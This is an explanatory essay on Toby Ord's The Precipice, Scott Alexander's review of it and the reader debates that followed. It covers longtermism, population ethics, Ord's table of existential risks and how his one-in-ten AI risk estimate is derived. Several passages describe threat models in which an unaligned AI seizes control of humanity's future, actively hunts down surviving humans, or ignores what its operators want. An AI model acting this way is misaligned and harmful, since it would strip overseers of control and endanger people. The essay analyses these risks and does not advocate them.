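# Scott Alexander's review of The Precipice and Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of AI risk

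## The book, the review and why they put the future first

*The Precipice* (2020) is a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He gives the largest share, 1 in 10, to artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with what humans want. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, reviewed the book soon after it came out. His readers argued about it at length in the comments, and he replied to some of those comments.

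Ord worked on global poverty before he turned to this subject. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members promise part of their income to effective charities. Andy Fitch, who interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, reports that its members have pledged over 1.5 billion dollars, and lists the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the British government among the bodies Ord has advised. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord has also promised to live on £18,000 a year and has signed over the book's advance and royalties to charities that work on the long-term future. Alexander emphasizes this history in his *Book Review* (2020). He thinks Ord was amazing at fighting poverty, and stopped because he decided that protecting the future mattered more.

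The book appeared on 5 March 2020, according to the entry *The Precipice* on the EA Forum, though Alexander gives the date as 3 March. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement Ord helped to start that tries to do as much good as possible by careful reasoning. The pandemic stopped the book tour and dominated the news, so Ord's publicist asked Alexander to help spread the word. Alexander's review followed in early April, in four parts: why losing the future would be so bad; the individual risks; why people neglect them and what to do about it; and Ord's table of estimates, with Alexander's reaction to it.

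### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord is concerned with more than extinction. In *The Precipice* he defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential catastrophe as the destruction itself. He sorts these catastrophes by the lasting future each would bring. Extinction would leave a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse would leave a world without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization would survive "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

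An asteroid that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

Ord's 1 in 6 covers extinction, collapse and dystopia together, so 5 in 6 is the chance of reaching 2120 with humanity's potential intact. Alexander mentions permanent dystopia and notes that Ord has little to say about it. But when he discusses the table of estimates, he describes 5 in 6 as the chance that the human race survives until 2120. That chance has to be higher, by the probability of a catastrophe that leaves people alive.

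### The argument from the size of the future

Alexander introduces the argument with a story of his own. Adam finds that the Garden of Eden has motorcycles, and Eve challenges him to a race. He enjoys danger and doesn't fear death. But if either of them hits a rock and dies, everyone who would have come after them will never be born, and there will be no songs, books or moon landings. So perhaps he shouldn't race, and the two of them should hide in the safest cave they can find.

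Without the motorcycles, the argument looks something like this:

1. The future could hold vastly more people than are alive now.
2. A life in the far future counts for as much as a life today.
3. If people who would have had good lives never come to exist, that is a loss.
4. An existential catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of this, and nobody could undo it.
5. The chance of one in the coming century is substantial, and people can lower it.
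6. So lowering it should be among humanity's highest priorities, well above where concern for present people alone would put it.

For the first premise, Ord points out that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, enough for millions of generations, and that people who reached other worlds might have trillions of years. Alexander reckons that the population has grown about five-billion-fold since Eden and could do so again if humans filled the galaxy, reaching some 4 × 10^19 people. The moral outlook that takes such numbers seriously is called longtermism. *Against Longtermism* (2022), a blog post by a philosopher who admired the book but rejects the outlook, stresses that Ord means far more than a thousand years by "the long term".

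The second premise rules out discounting, the economists' practice of giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At 1 percent a year, it takes about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now to equal one life today. When a reader raised discounting, Alexander replied by summarizing the book's Appendix A. People can invest the money they have now, and their descendants will probably be richer, but these reasons for discounting money don't apply to lives. The remaining reason is impatience, which Alexander says people feel about their own marshmallows but not about a starving orphan's. Ord also thinks discounting lives gives silly results, such as letting the whole modern US population die to spare one caveman a slight inconvenience.

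A commenter called Matt M gave a better reason against spending on the distant future, which is that the future is uncertain. If a rogue AI is going to wipe everyone out in ten years, money spent on the climate of 2150 is wasted. That possibility should count against the spending, but the way another commenter accounted for it seems right to me. The uncertainty lowers the probability that the spending helps anyone, but it doesn't change the value of the lives.

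If a genie guaranteed that the spending would work, a discount for the chance of failure would disappear, but a discount on the value of future lives would remain. Matt M accepted this, assuming that future lives count equally.

Ord illustrates the fifth premise by comparing the present age to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 stretched over a couple of centuries, a period of unusual danger that people have to get through and that then ends. In *The Precipice* he traces the danger to power that has outgrown wisdom, and expects the next few centuries to settle the matter. One reader objected that a nuclear war in 1962 would not have wiped out humanity. That may be true, but the comparison is about the danger being temporary, and the argument depends on that. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 every century, humanity could expect to last only about six centuries, and most of the trillions of future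 people would never exist, whatever anyone did this century.

One commenter objected to the cave passage, writing that nobody reaches the stars from a cave. Alexander conceded that Ord wants technology to keep developing, only very carefully, and he considered cutting the passage. Another reader went further, arguing that an Adam too timid to race would have been too timid to eat the apple, and that settling the solar system will take people who accept calculated risks, including some existential ones. This is a fair objection to the story, but it weakens the argument less, because a humanity that stayed in the cave forever would also have thrown away its potential.

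Near the end of the review, Alexander does the calculation he imagines Ord doing. He calls this psychoanalysis, and he does the arithmetic himself rather than quoting it from the book. One sixth of 10 billion deaths is about 1.7 billion. One sixth of the hundreds of trillions of people who would then never exist is tens of trillions. Even 100 trillion future people, the low end of that range, would outnumber the living by 10,000 to 1. On the same figures, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 10 million present lives and 100 billion future ones in expectation.

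The calculation repeats the mistake about survival by treating every existential catastrophe as one that kills everybody. A dystopia would leave billions of people alive but badly off, and the calculation does not account for them.

### Whether never existing can harm anyone

Alexander found the book's opening sixty pages, on how bad it would be if everyone died, a little excessive, because it seemed to him that most people already agreed. Ord said in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that many people would accept that the long-term future matters as much as the present, but don't act on it. The comments under the review suggest that plenty of people don't accept that the two matter equally.

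The main dissenter was a reader called blacktrance, who defended a person-affecting view: an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. Suppose something had destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. Blacktrance thinks that would have been bad for the creatures alive at the time but obviously not for us, because there would have been no "us" for it to be bad for. On this view, death is bad for someone because it cuts their life short, but someone who never exists has no life that could go better or worse. Blacktrance uses a scenario like the one in Alexander's story to support the opposite conclusion, and this shows why the story is so persuasive. The people who hear it are among those the crash would have prevented from existing, and they can mind that only because they do exist.

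Another reader, Aotho, asked why a stranger's claim to go on living should outrank the claim of someone who might yet live. A reader called 10240 answered that the number of possible people is endless. If their wish to exist counted, nearly all of them would already be suffering something like death, and living people would have a duty to have as many babies as possible. 10240 concluded that only existing people's preferences matter, including their preferences about the future.

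Then len objected that your future self doesn't exist yet either, so by the same reasoning your future years shouldn't count. Blacktrance replied that only the life has to exist, and that a life is better or worse as a whole. I think that reply works. The objection is stronger against 10240's version, which rests on what people want now. As len pointed out, that version would give no weight to the future of someone who temporarily wants to die.

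Several commenters worked through a harder problem for the view, which comes from Ord's old teacher, Derek Parfit. A woman is on a medication. If she conceives now, her child will have health problems and die at 40; if she waits a month, she will have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But she would have a different child next month, and the child she conceives now would have a life worth living and could not have been born otherwise, so it is unclear whom she harms by not waiting. The same puzzle arises when one generation uses up the Earth's resources and so changes who is born later. Blacktrance answered by treating "my child" as whichever child one ends up having, so that it can be better for "the child" to arrive next month, and better for "the future population" to be a happy one. Another commenter objected that this kind of reasoning would mean parents harm their child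 if they adopt a sick boy nobody else wants instead of a healthy boy whom many families would take.

One reader argued that having children is permissible, despite a small risk of a life of pure suffering, because the much larger chance of a happy life outweighs it. Blacktrance denied that a happy life is better for the child than never existing, and held that parents may have a child because they want one and it will probably not be bad for the child. This view is uncomfortable when applied to the whole species, because every future generation will include some people whose lives are not worth living. If the happy lives can't make up for them, a painless end to humanity starts to look like an improvement.

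Ord gives two answers to this in his notes. The first is that humanity's descendants might be able to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. The second is that nobody can be sure the person-affecting view is true and extinction can't be reversed, so it is wiser to survive and keep the choice open. The second answer is better, but survival can also close off choices. By Ord's definition, a dystopia may be permanent, and people trapped in one could not choose to leave it.

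### The case without future people

If blacktrance is right, premise 3 fails and Alexander's total shrinks by 99.99 percent. Blacktrance still thought existential risks mattered, but much less. Blacktrance also counted unborn people who are going to exist, and agreed that a law sacrificing every child born in 2100 would be wrong. Another reader thought concern for the living already provides nearly all the reason to protect the future, since children born today will care about grandchildren who may die more than a century from now. Many living people also want humanity to continue after them. A person-affecting view can count that wish, though nobody in the thread had a way to quantify it.

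The EA Forum quotes Ord as saying that "there is already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects" of an existential catastrophe, and that nobody has to be a longtermist to accept it. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* lists this as one of five foundations he offers for concern about existential risk. The other four are the future, a debt to past generations, the virtues of humanity as a whole, and the possibility that humans are the only reasoning beings in the universe. *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, an interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports his view that this concern is justified under almost any moral framework.

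The immediate case is strong on Ord's numbers. An expected 1.7 billion deaths over a century is about 17 million a year, close to a third of all deaths worldwide today. But leaving out the future changes which disasters matter most. If only existing people count, a plague that kills 99 percent of them is 99 percent as bad as one that kills everybody. For Ord, almost all the value at stake depends on the last 1 percent surviving, because they could rebuild. Dystopia remains just as important, since the people living in it would exist and would suffer. This point about dystopia may be one way to defend the claim in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the case for putting the far future first holds under several views in population ethics, the branch of ethics about who and how many should exist.

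The immediate case also depends much more on the estimate. If we count hundreds of trillions of future people, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would still mean an expected loss of hundreds of billions of lives. Without them, the expected loss is 10 million lives over the century, or 100,000 a year, which is fewer than many ordinary diseases take.

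## How the risks are ranked and added up

In Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance that each of several causes will bring about an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Here are his estimates from largest to smallest, with a note on what each one is mainly based on.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Expert forecasts and judgement |
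| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | Judgement |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Climate models, and judgement about survivors |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Climate models, and judgement about survivors |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Mostly an allowance for unknowns |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Human survival so far, adjusted for modern life |
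| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Geological record |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Past impacts and telescope surveys |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Astronomy |
| **All natural risks** | 1 in 10,000 | |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | 1 in 6 | |
| **Total** | 1 in 6 | |

Anthropogenic risks come from human activity. The "other" ones are lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments.

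### Natural risks

Ord can put an upper limit on natural risk without listing the dangers. If nature had a chance *r* of wiping out humanity in each century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries would be (1 − *r*)^1000. That would be about 0.004 percent if *r* were 1 in 100, which would make our survival astonishing, but about 37 percent if *r* were 1 in 1,000, which would make it unsurprising.

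Alexander assumes 100,000 years of human history, or 1,000 centuries. Ord uses 200,000 years, and told AlterNet that the natural risk "couldn't really be 1 percent per century". At that rate, humanity would have had about a 2-in-a-billion chance of surviving 2,000 centuries.

In 2019 Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall calculated limits on the risk of natural extinction. According to Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*, they found that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Humanity would have had a 10 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, and less than a one-in-a-million chance if it were 1 in 14,000.

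The tighter of these bounds is about 1 in 870 per century, well above Ord's 1 in 10,000, so he needs other evidence to get that low. One kind is how long species last, which a commenter put at about a million years on average. That is 10,000 centuries, which implies a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century.

Another kind of estimate comes from studying the dangers one at a time. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth once every few hundred million years. Astronomers have tracked nearly all the large ones, and Alexander reports that this brings the chance of such an impact in the next century below 1 in 150 million. The table's figure is higher because it also covers comets and smaller asteroids.

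The review is misleading about supervolcanoes. Alexander converts a rate of about one large eruption every 80,000 years into a risk of 1 in 800 per century, but that is the chance of an eruption rather than of extinction. Humans have lived through eruptions on this scale, and *Global catastrophic risk* notes that most would be too small to wipe humanity out. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 implies that about one eruption in twelve would be an existential catastrophe. His estimate still makes supervolcanoes 100 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets combined, as Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) point out in introducing their 80,000 Hours interview with him, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*.

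Research into deflecting asteroids may make the danger from them worse, because people who learn to push asteroids away could use the same skill to push one closer. Nobody knows how likely that is, but Alexander points out that it could easily be higher than the 1 in 150 million figure for natural asteroids. So most of the worry about asteroids this century should probably be about someone using one as a weapon. A reader objected that people who could redirect asteroids easily could also spot a hostile one and turn it back. According to Wiblin and colleagues, no known method would work on an asteroid big enough to cause extinction. That weakens both the case for deflection research and the case against it, since a method too weak to turn such an asteroid away is presumably too weak to aim one.

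None of this sets an upper limit on the risk from new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and even if they had a 50 percent chance per century of ending humanity, people would more likely than not have survived to 2020.

A reader called Bugmaster couldn't see how AI could be 100,000 times as risky as asteroids when nobody knows how to build a dangerous AI. Bugmaster thought that, by the same reasoning, people should be preparing for demons. Another reader, 10240, replied that demons have never appeared in hundreds of millions of years and nobody is doing anything to make them more likely, so the past puts an upper limit on their probability. It puts no such limit on the risk from AI, because people are working hard on AI. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to start from a one-in-a-million figure, but it gives no particular reason to choose 1 in 10.

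### Anthropogenic risks

Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. The arsenals could destroy the major cities and kill most people, but killing everyone is much harder. Smoke from burning cities might cause a nuclear winter, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests for years. But Alexander reports that temperate and inland regions would probably be hit hardest. Tropical islands, Australia and New Zealand would have a good chance of keeping enough people alive to start again.

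A commenter called bean thought even this was too gloomy. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,500 warheads, and bean expected only 500 or 600 to hit cities. Bean also considered the theory of nuclear winter discredited since 1991, when burning oil wells in Kuwait failed to produce the cooling that some had predicted. Alexander replied by citing Ord's source, the climate scientist Alan Robock, whose newer models predict cooling that lasts about five times as long as in early estimates. Another commenter, who described the thinking at Ord's institute in Oxford, agreed that nuclear winter is not very likely, but thought it overconfident to put its plausibility below 10 percent. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki didn't, and it would be unethical to test this again. All of them expected survivors, so the dispute affects the estimated death toll more than it affects nuclear war's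 place in the table.

Ord also puts the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000. His worst case is 13 to 20°C of warming by 2300, which would be a tragedy without parallel but would leave places like Greenland habitable. The existential worry is runaway warming that boils away the oceans, as may have happened on Venus. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues about a paper in *Nature* which found that no amount of carbon dioxide could do this. He was alarmed to learn that scientists are less sure whether it could cause a "moist greenhouse" with some 40°C of warming.

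A reader suggested another way warming could threaten people, even in Greenland. In a warmer ocean, less oxygen reaches the depths, and bacteria that live without it produce hydrogen sulfide, perhaps enough to poison the air. Some researchers blame this for the worst mass extinction on record. The reader thought it would take about 10°C of warming, which Ord's worst case exceeds, so having cool places to flee to doesn't guarantee that humanity would survive.

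Ord adds 1 in 1,000 for all other environmental damage. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the EA Forum researcher MichaelA (2020) found this surprisingly high and suspected that nuclear war and climate change are both more dangerous. The specific dangers do look modest. Losing every pollinator, for instance, would cut world crop production by only 3 to 8 percent.

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at more than 300 times the risk from natural ones. He counts even natural pandemics as anthropogenic, because dense cities, travel and contact with animals have changed how diseases spread. But people now also have antibiotics, quarantine and an understanding of germs. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he can't be sure how these changes balance out, and he leaves the risk roughly where it was for earlier humans.

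The people behind an engineered pandemic may be trying to kill everyone, whereas a natural pathogen evolves to spread and kills its host only insofar as that helps it spread. Ord attributes little of the risk to scientists who make diseases more dangerous in order to study them, since the results are only somewhat worse than the wild strains. He is more worried about military programs and about cults that might want to end humanity, although cults have far fewer resources.

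Several readers doubted that any disease could kill everyone. They argued that isolated tribes and well-stocked survivalists would escape, and one reader recalled that even the deadliest human plagues killed 30 to 50 percent. The most extreme cases they found were in animals. Myxomatosis killed as many as 99.8 percent of Australia's rabbits, but the population recovered. The same death rate among 8 billion people would leave 16 million alive. However, a fungus has driven several frog species extinct, and a contagious cancer has killed nearly all the Tasmanian devils in some areas.

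Disease can wipe out a species, as it has with some frogs, but nobody can derive Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for humans from that. His estimate depends on what he thinks biotechnology will make possible over a century. Alexander otherwise praises Ord's care, but says this part of the book feels rushed.

Ord ranks AI first, at 1 in 10, based on the chance that AI surpasses humans this century and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Alexander gives two reasons to take this risk so seriously. First, AI is new, so humanity's long survival is no reassurance. Second, people on remote islands or in Antarctica could keep humanity going after a nuclear war, but they are less likely to survive an AI that could be actively trying to eliminate humanity. An engineered virus may have a hostile designer, but the virus itself can't adjust its strategy to reach people it missed.

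MichaelA wasn't sure which AI risks Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers. Ord concentrates on an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of powerful ones. If the estimate excludes the last two, the gap between AI and the other risks is larger than the table shows.

Next in the table are two groups that the review barely discusses, including unforeseen risks, at 1 in 30. One reader asked how anyone could be that specific about unforeseen risks, and another answered that the estimate has only one significant figure. There is some reason to make the number large, since many of the known threats were discovered in the past hundred years, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he sees no particular sign of the discoveries ending.

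Ord puts the combined risk from the five "other" risks at 1 in 50. If that were split evenly, each would be 1 in 250, or four times the risk from nuclear war. Yet MichaelA noticed that none of Ord's policy recommendations is specifically about any of these five.

### How much to trust the ranking

Ord kept refuting bad arguments for worrying, which surprised Alexander, who had expected an alarmist book. Alexander was most interested in how low most of the numbers in the table are. He usually raises other people's tiny probabilities because their models may be wrong, citing smart people who put Donald Trump's chance of winning in 2016 at 1 percent or less. He makes an exception for Ord, who explains this problem to his readers, adds an allowance for unknowns and uses observed rates where he can.

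Humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries, which is a good reason to trust the figures for natural risks. Even if astronomers have made a mistake about exploding stars, that record limits how bad the mistake can be. There is no such check on the four largest figures, which make up about 98 percent of the risk in the table and rest mostly on judgement. One commenter concluded that Ord's results are worthless.

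In an essay on ScienceAlert, Steven Stern asks where the 1 in 6 comes from and what it means. The question is fair because Ord's table mixes measured rates with personal judgements. The asteroid figure starts from past impacts and tracked orbits, while the AI figure expresses how confident Ord is about something that has never happened. Stern is less concerned about rogue AI and large asteroids than about climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, whereas Ord's table puts the risk from AI at 100,000 times the risk from asteroids.

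Even so, rough numbers can be good enough for a ranking. Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. That range puts the risk from AI between about 1 in 30 and 3 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10, so pandemics could rank above AI. Nuclear war would be at most about 1 in 330, still below all of the top four.

MichaelA thought that limiting the error to a factor of three was remarkably confident for this subject, and that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. If the estimates could be off by a factor of ten, the risks from nuclear war and AI could both be 1 in 100.

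In a 2022 review for *Risk Analysis*, Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, calls the book an excellent contribution but faults its use of quantitative risk analysis, its emphasis on only the most extreme catastrophes and its strong belief in the resilience of civilization. That belief helps keep nuclear war and climate change low in Ord's table. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance this century of a war that wrecks civilization everywhere. If the survivors had a 2 percent chance of failing to rebuild, the existential risk would be 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war. If they had a 20 percent chance of failing, it would be 1 in 100.

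Ord bases his optimism on history and on the resources survivors would have. Isolated peoples have founded civilizations at least seven times. Survivors would have crops, livestock and the ruins of cities, where they could get iron by reworking old railings instead of smelting ore. One reader replied that a few tens of thousands of scattered people couldn't support specialists, and wondered what railings would mean to their descendants five generations later. Others pointed to the recovery from the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age, and to Sequoyah, who couldn't read but created a writing system for Cherokee once he knew that writing was possible. Both examples are encouraging, but most of the world was intact in each case.

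Another reader found it ludicrous to focus on everyone dying when losing 99 percent of civilization would be disaster enough. The reader argued that such a loss would delay the settlement of other planets, leaving more time for something else to wipe out humanity. Alexander replied that Ord agrees and considers such disasters very bad for that reason.

The table lists catastrophes by their direct cause, so it doesn't show well how much war between great powers adds to the risk. Wiblin and colleagues report that Ord attributes more than a percentage point of existential risk this century to such a war. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, so most of it must be counted in other rows. A war might, for example, push countries to make deadlier pathogens or rush AI development.

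One commenter pointed out that a smaller disaster could also lower the risk from AI by setting technology back. The commenter 10240 thought such disasters were too unlikely to make much difference. That seems right for this century. Even if there were a 5 percent chance of such a disaster and it completely ruled out dangerous AI, the risk from AI would fall only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent.

### Adding up to 1 in 6

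The separate estimates add up to 19 percent. That is a little too high, because humanity can lose its future only once, and simple addition double-counts the cases where two catastrophes would each have been enough. If the risks are independent, the right method is to multiply the chances of escaping each one:

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 ≈ 0.82

The first four numbers are for the top four rows, and the last is for everything else. The combined risk is about 18 percent, or somewhat less if the dangers tend to occur together, for instance because a badly governed world would mishandle both AI and biotechnology. Ord's 1 in 6, or about 17 percent, is a reasonable rounding.

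Ord's total already assumes that people will put much more effort into these risks as the dangers grow. Without that effort, he suggests, the total would be more like 1 in 3. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he thinks people will take out in time. Anyone who expects governments to carry on as they are would therefore start from a higher number than the one in the table.

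### Later centuries

Aotho calculated that if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving the next four centuries would be (5/6)^4, or about 48 percent. The chance of catastrophe would pass 90 percent by 3320 and 99 percent by 4620. Alexander has something similar in mind when he imagines Ord watching the risk add up over the centuries until it is arbitrarily high.

10240 objected that the largest risk, AI, doesn't repeat in this way. Either nobody ever builds AGI (AI that outperforms people at almost everything), or the first one is friendly, or it is unfriendly. If the first is friendly, it should greatly reduce the danger from later ones. Ord gives a 50 percent chance of AGI this century, and 10240 assumed a 40 percent chance of it coming later and a 10 percent chance of it never coming. That makes a 90 percent chance that AGI is ever built. With a 1 in 5 chance that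 it is unfriendly, the risk from AI over all time is 18 percent.

This is a good correction, but it applies only to AI. The other risks come to about 9 percent a century. If they stayed at that level, the chance of surviving four centuries would be about 69 percent leaving AI out, and about 57 percent if the full 18 percent risk from AI fell within that time. 10240 expected the other risks to fall too, though new ones would appear.

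Aotho objected that AI is a series of hurdles, not a single one. An AI that improves itself has to make a successor that shares its values, and the successor has to do the same. If each step carries the same chance of a mistake, however small, a mistake eventually becomes almost certain. Another reader pointed out that the chance could fall with each step. If humans have a 1 percent chance of getting it wrong, the first AI 0.1 percent, the next 0.01 percent, and so on, the total stays below 1.2 percent. Aotho called this wishful thinking, because each generation would also face harder problems than the last.

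The same mathematics applies to existential risk as a whole. Any constant risk, however small, will eventually lead to a catastrophe, but a risk that shrinks fast enough may never do so. If the risk started at 1 in 6 and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

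## How the one-in-ten figure is built, and the objections to each step

Alexander's review did not originally include Ord's explanation of why he puts the risk from AI so high. When the reader Bugmaster complained in the comments on Slate Star Codex that the calculation made no sense, Alexander quoted a passage from the book in reply. He called the passage basically a description of Bayesian reasoning, in which one starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. He also found it unusually eloquent and said he might add it to the post, which now includes it.

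The reasoning in the passage goes roughly like this:

1. Start with a probability that reflects your overall impressions of the danger, not with a tiny one, and adjust it for the scientific evidence.
2. Experts as a group think there is about a 1 in 2 chance that people will develop AGI in the coming century.
3. If they do, nobody should be shocked if AI agents that outperform humans across the board "inherit our future".
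4. The overall chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10.

Ord puts no number on the third step in this passage. One reader, who thought AGI about 75 percent likely, asked where the other 90 percent of the probability had gone, and another reader worked out the missing number by division:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, given AGI)

0.1 = 0.5 × 0.2

So the chance of catastrophe given AGI is 1 in 5. These figures imply a 50 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, a 40 percent chance that it arrives without causing a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that it arrives and causes one. The reader who did the division acknowledged that Ord might instead think AGI is less likely to arrive than the experts do, but more dangerous than the 1 in 5 figure implies.

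The division assumes that AI can ruin humanity's future only if AGI comes first. Ord's estimate also covers only catastrophes within the century, so it would exclude a case where people built AGI in 2115 and lost control of it in 2125. The chance that AGI eventually goes wrong could therefore be higher than 1 in 5.

### What "unaligned AI" covers

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA separates five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI might not be trying to do what its operators want. It might try, but make a terrible mistake. It might serve someone malicious. It might give humanity what people think they value rather than what they would want on reflection. And a system with no goals of its own might do harm as a side effect, for instance by undermining nuclear deterrence.

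Ord writes mostly about the first of these, the scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in *Superintelligence*, where an AI plans to seize power. He also notes that the builders may not be aiming at human values, and may care more about "winning wars or maximising profits". That second possibility sounds more like an AI that does what its operators want.

MichaelA saw three ways to read Ord's 1 in 10. It might cover all five dangers. It might cover only some of them because Ord thinks the rest are negligible, though that is hard to believe when his table includes a one-in-a-billion risk. Or it might cover only some of them because Ord gives no figure for the rest.

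MichaelA tentatively thinks that each of the first four dangers could be substantial, and that none outweighs the other three combined. If Ord's 1 in 10 covered only the first danger, MichaelA's view would imply a total of roughly 1 in 5 or more. Ord's table may already include some of the extra risk elsewhere, since a tyranny kept in power by obedient AI would also be one of the lasting dystopias he counts under "other" risks.

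### Starting from impressions

Ord contrasts his method with a sceptical one, which starts from an extremely small probability and raises it only for hard evidence. He says the two methods converge when there is a lot of evidence, but the starting point can matter when there isn't.

Bayes's rule shows why. You multiply your starting odds by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely you would be to see that evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a sceptic starts at 1 in a million and someone else starts at 1 in 10. Evidence with a strength of 10 moves the sceptic to about 1 in 100,000 and the other person to 53 percent. Evidence with a strength of a billion moves both above 99.9 percent. Ord concedes that the evidence and arguments about AI are "far from watertight", so the result depends heavily on the starting point.

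Bugmaster thought Bayesian reasoning was weak because anyone who starts with a high enough probability can reach any conclusion, and gave creationism as an example. At first Bugmaster took the 1 in 2 to be Ord's starting probability for a catastrophe. A reader called bholly pointed out that it is Ord's estimate of the chance of AGI. Bugmaster accepted the correction but still thought Ord's method would justify preparing for demons.

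10240 argued that AI differs from demons because people are working on AI but not on demons. If researchers were producing small demons and planning to try for bigger ones, it would be reasonable to worry about demons too, 10240 added.

Bugmaster denied that anyone was working on AGI, arguing that the AI of the time did narrow tasks and a general one would be different in kind. 10240 replied that nobody in 1850 had a concrete plan for powered, controlled flight, so by Bugmaster's method it would have seemed no more likely in the next century than in any earlier one. But flight already had a real chance, because engineers had steam engines, though these were too heavy to fly, and inventors were trying out crude flying machines.

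Bugmaster replied that flight is far easier than AGI, and that people who worry about AI are more like balloonists planning a trip to the Moon. The comparison doesn't help Bugmaster much, because people reached the Moon less than 120 years after 1850, though not by balloon.

Another reader suggested a test for anyone who puts the risk from AI below 1 in 1,000. If they studied a thousand technologies and made one confident prediction about each, would they expect to be wrong at most once? Bugmaster said yes for some predictions, such as that cars will never travel faster than light. But physics seems to forbid faster-than-light travel, whereas human brains show that general intelligence is possible.

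The test is a good argument against starting at one in a million, but it doesn't justify 1 in 10, because a person who fails it has only learned not to go below about 1 in 1,000. Going from there to 1 in 10 depends on impressions, which may come from bad sources. One reader traced the fear of artificial beings back to *Frankenstein* and the legend of the Golem of Prague, and suggested that it expresses parents' fear of being rejected by their children. Impressions of AI are not evidence of danger to the extent that they come from stories like these.

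### The 1 in 2 chance of AGI

A reader called Briefling didn't like using expert opinion here. People who expect AI to be important are more likely to go into the field, and once there, they benefit from telling everyone how important it is. Briefling guessed that this skews their estimates a lot, but couldn't offer a better method. One alternative is to count how often people have succeeded at ambitious technologies that were physically possible. But it isn't clear whether to include alchemy or the Moon landing, and Briefling wouldn't trust the answer anyway, because people tend to reach the easier goals first.

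Another commenter defended the experts by pointing to the history of the atomic bomb and the computer. In the 1930s, experts clearly agreed that an atomic bomb was at least potentially possible, and on what the challenges were. Nobody could name the year it would be built, but experts could see the progress. Analog computers existed before 1900, and by the Second World War the American, British and German governments all thought more general machines were promising enough to fund. The commenter thought AGI was like these cases, because experts agree that it is possible and mostly disagree about which breakthroughs it needs.

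Experts have also been too pessimistic. A reader recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi still doubted in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that his team started the first reactor less than four years later. But another reader saw a big difference between the cases, because physicists in the 1930s knew the basic reactions behind the bomb, while nobody in 2020 knew the basic mechanisms of AGI.

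Another problem with the bomb and the computer as examples is that both worked. A fair test of expert opinion would also include failures, such as the fusion power stations that some physicists in the 1950s expected within a couple of decades.

A reader called VoiceOfTheVoid suggested correcting for the experts' probable bias by lowering their 50 percent estimate to 25 percent. If the chance of catastrophe given AGI stays at 1 in 5, Ord's total falls to 1 in 20.

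Bugmaster would have given a much lower figure, arguing in 2020 that "no one knows where to even begin". Most AI programs then did one narrow task each. Companies have since built single systems that can hold a conversation, write software and solve maths problems, so the objection is weaker now.

Progress like this is a reason to raise Ord's 1-in-2 chance that AGI arrives this century, but even if its arrival were certain, his total would only double, to 1 in 5. A higher chance of catastrophe given AGI could raise the total much further.

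### The 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe

The passage gives little support for this number. If nobody should be shocked when AI agents inherit the future, the chance could be 1 in 5, but it could also be 1 in 20 or 1 in 2.

On Slate Star Codex, bholly called 1 in 5 laughable, given how many different technologies people might call AGI, and found 1 in 100 more believable. That would lower Ord's total to 1 in 200. But a broad definition makes AGI less dangerous on average, because it includes milder systems, and also makes AGI more likely to arrive. Ord's definition is narrow, because it requires AI agents that outperform humans in almost every task.

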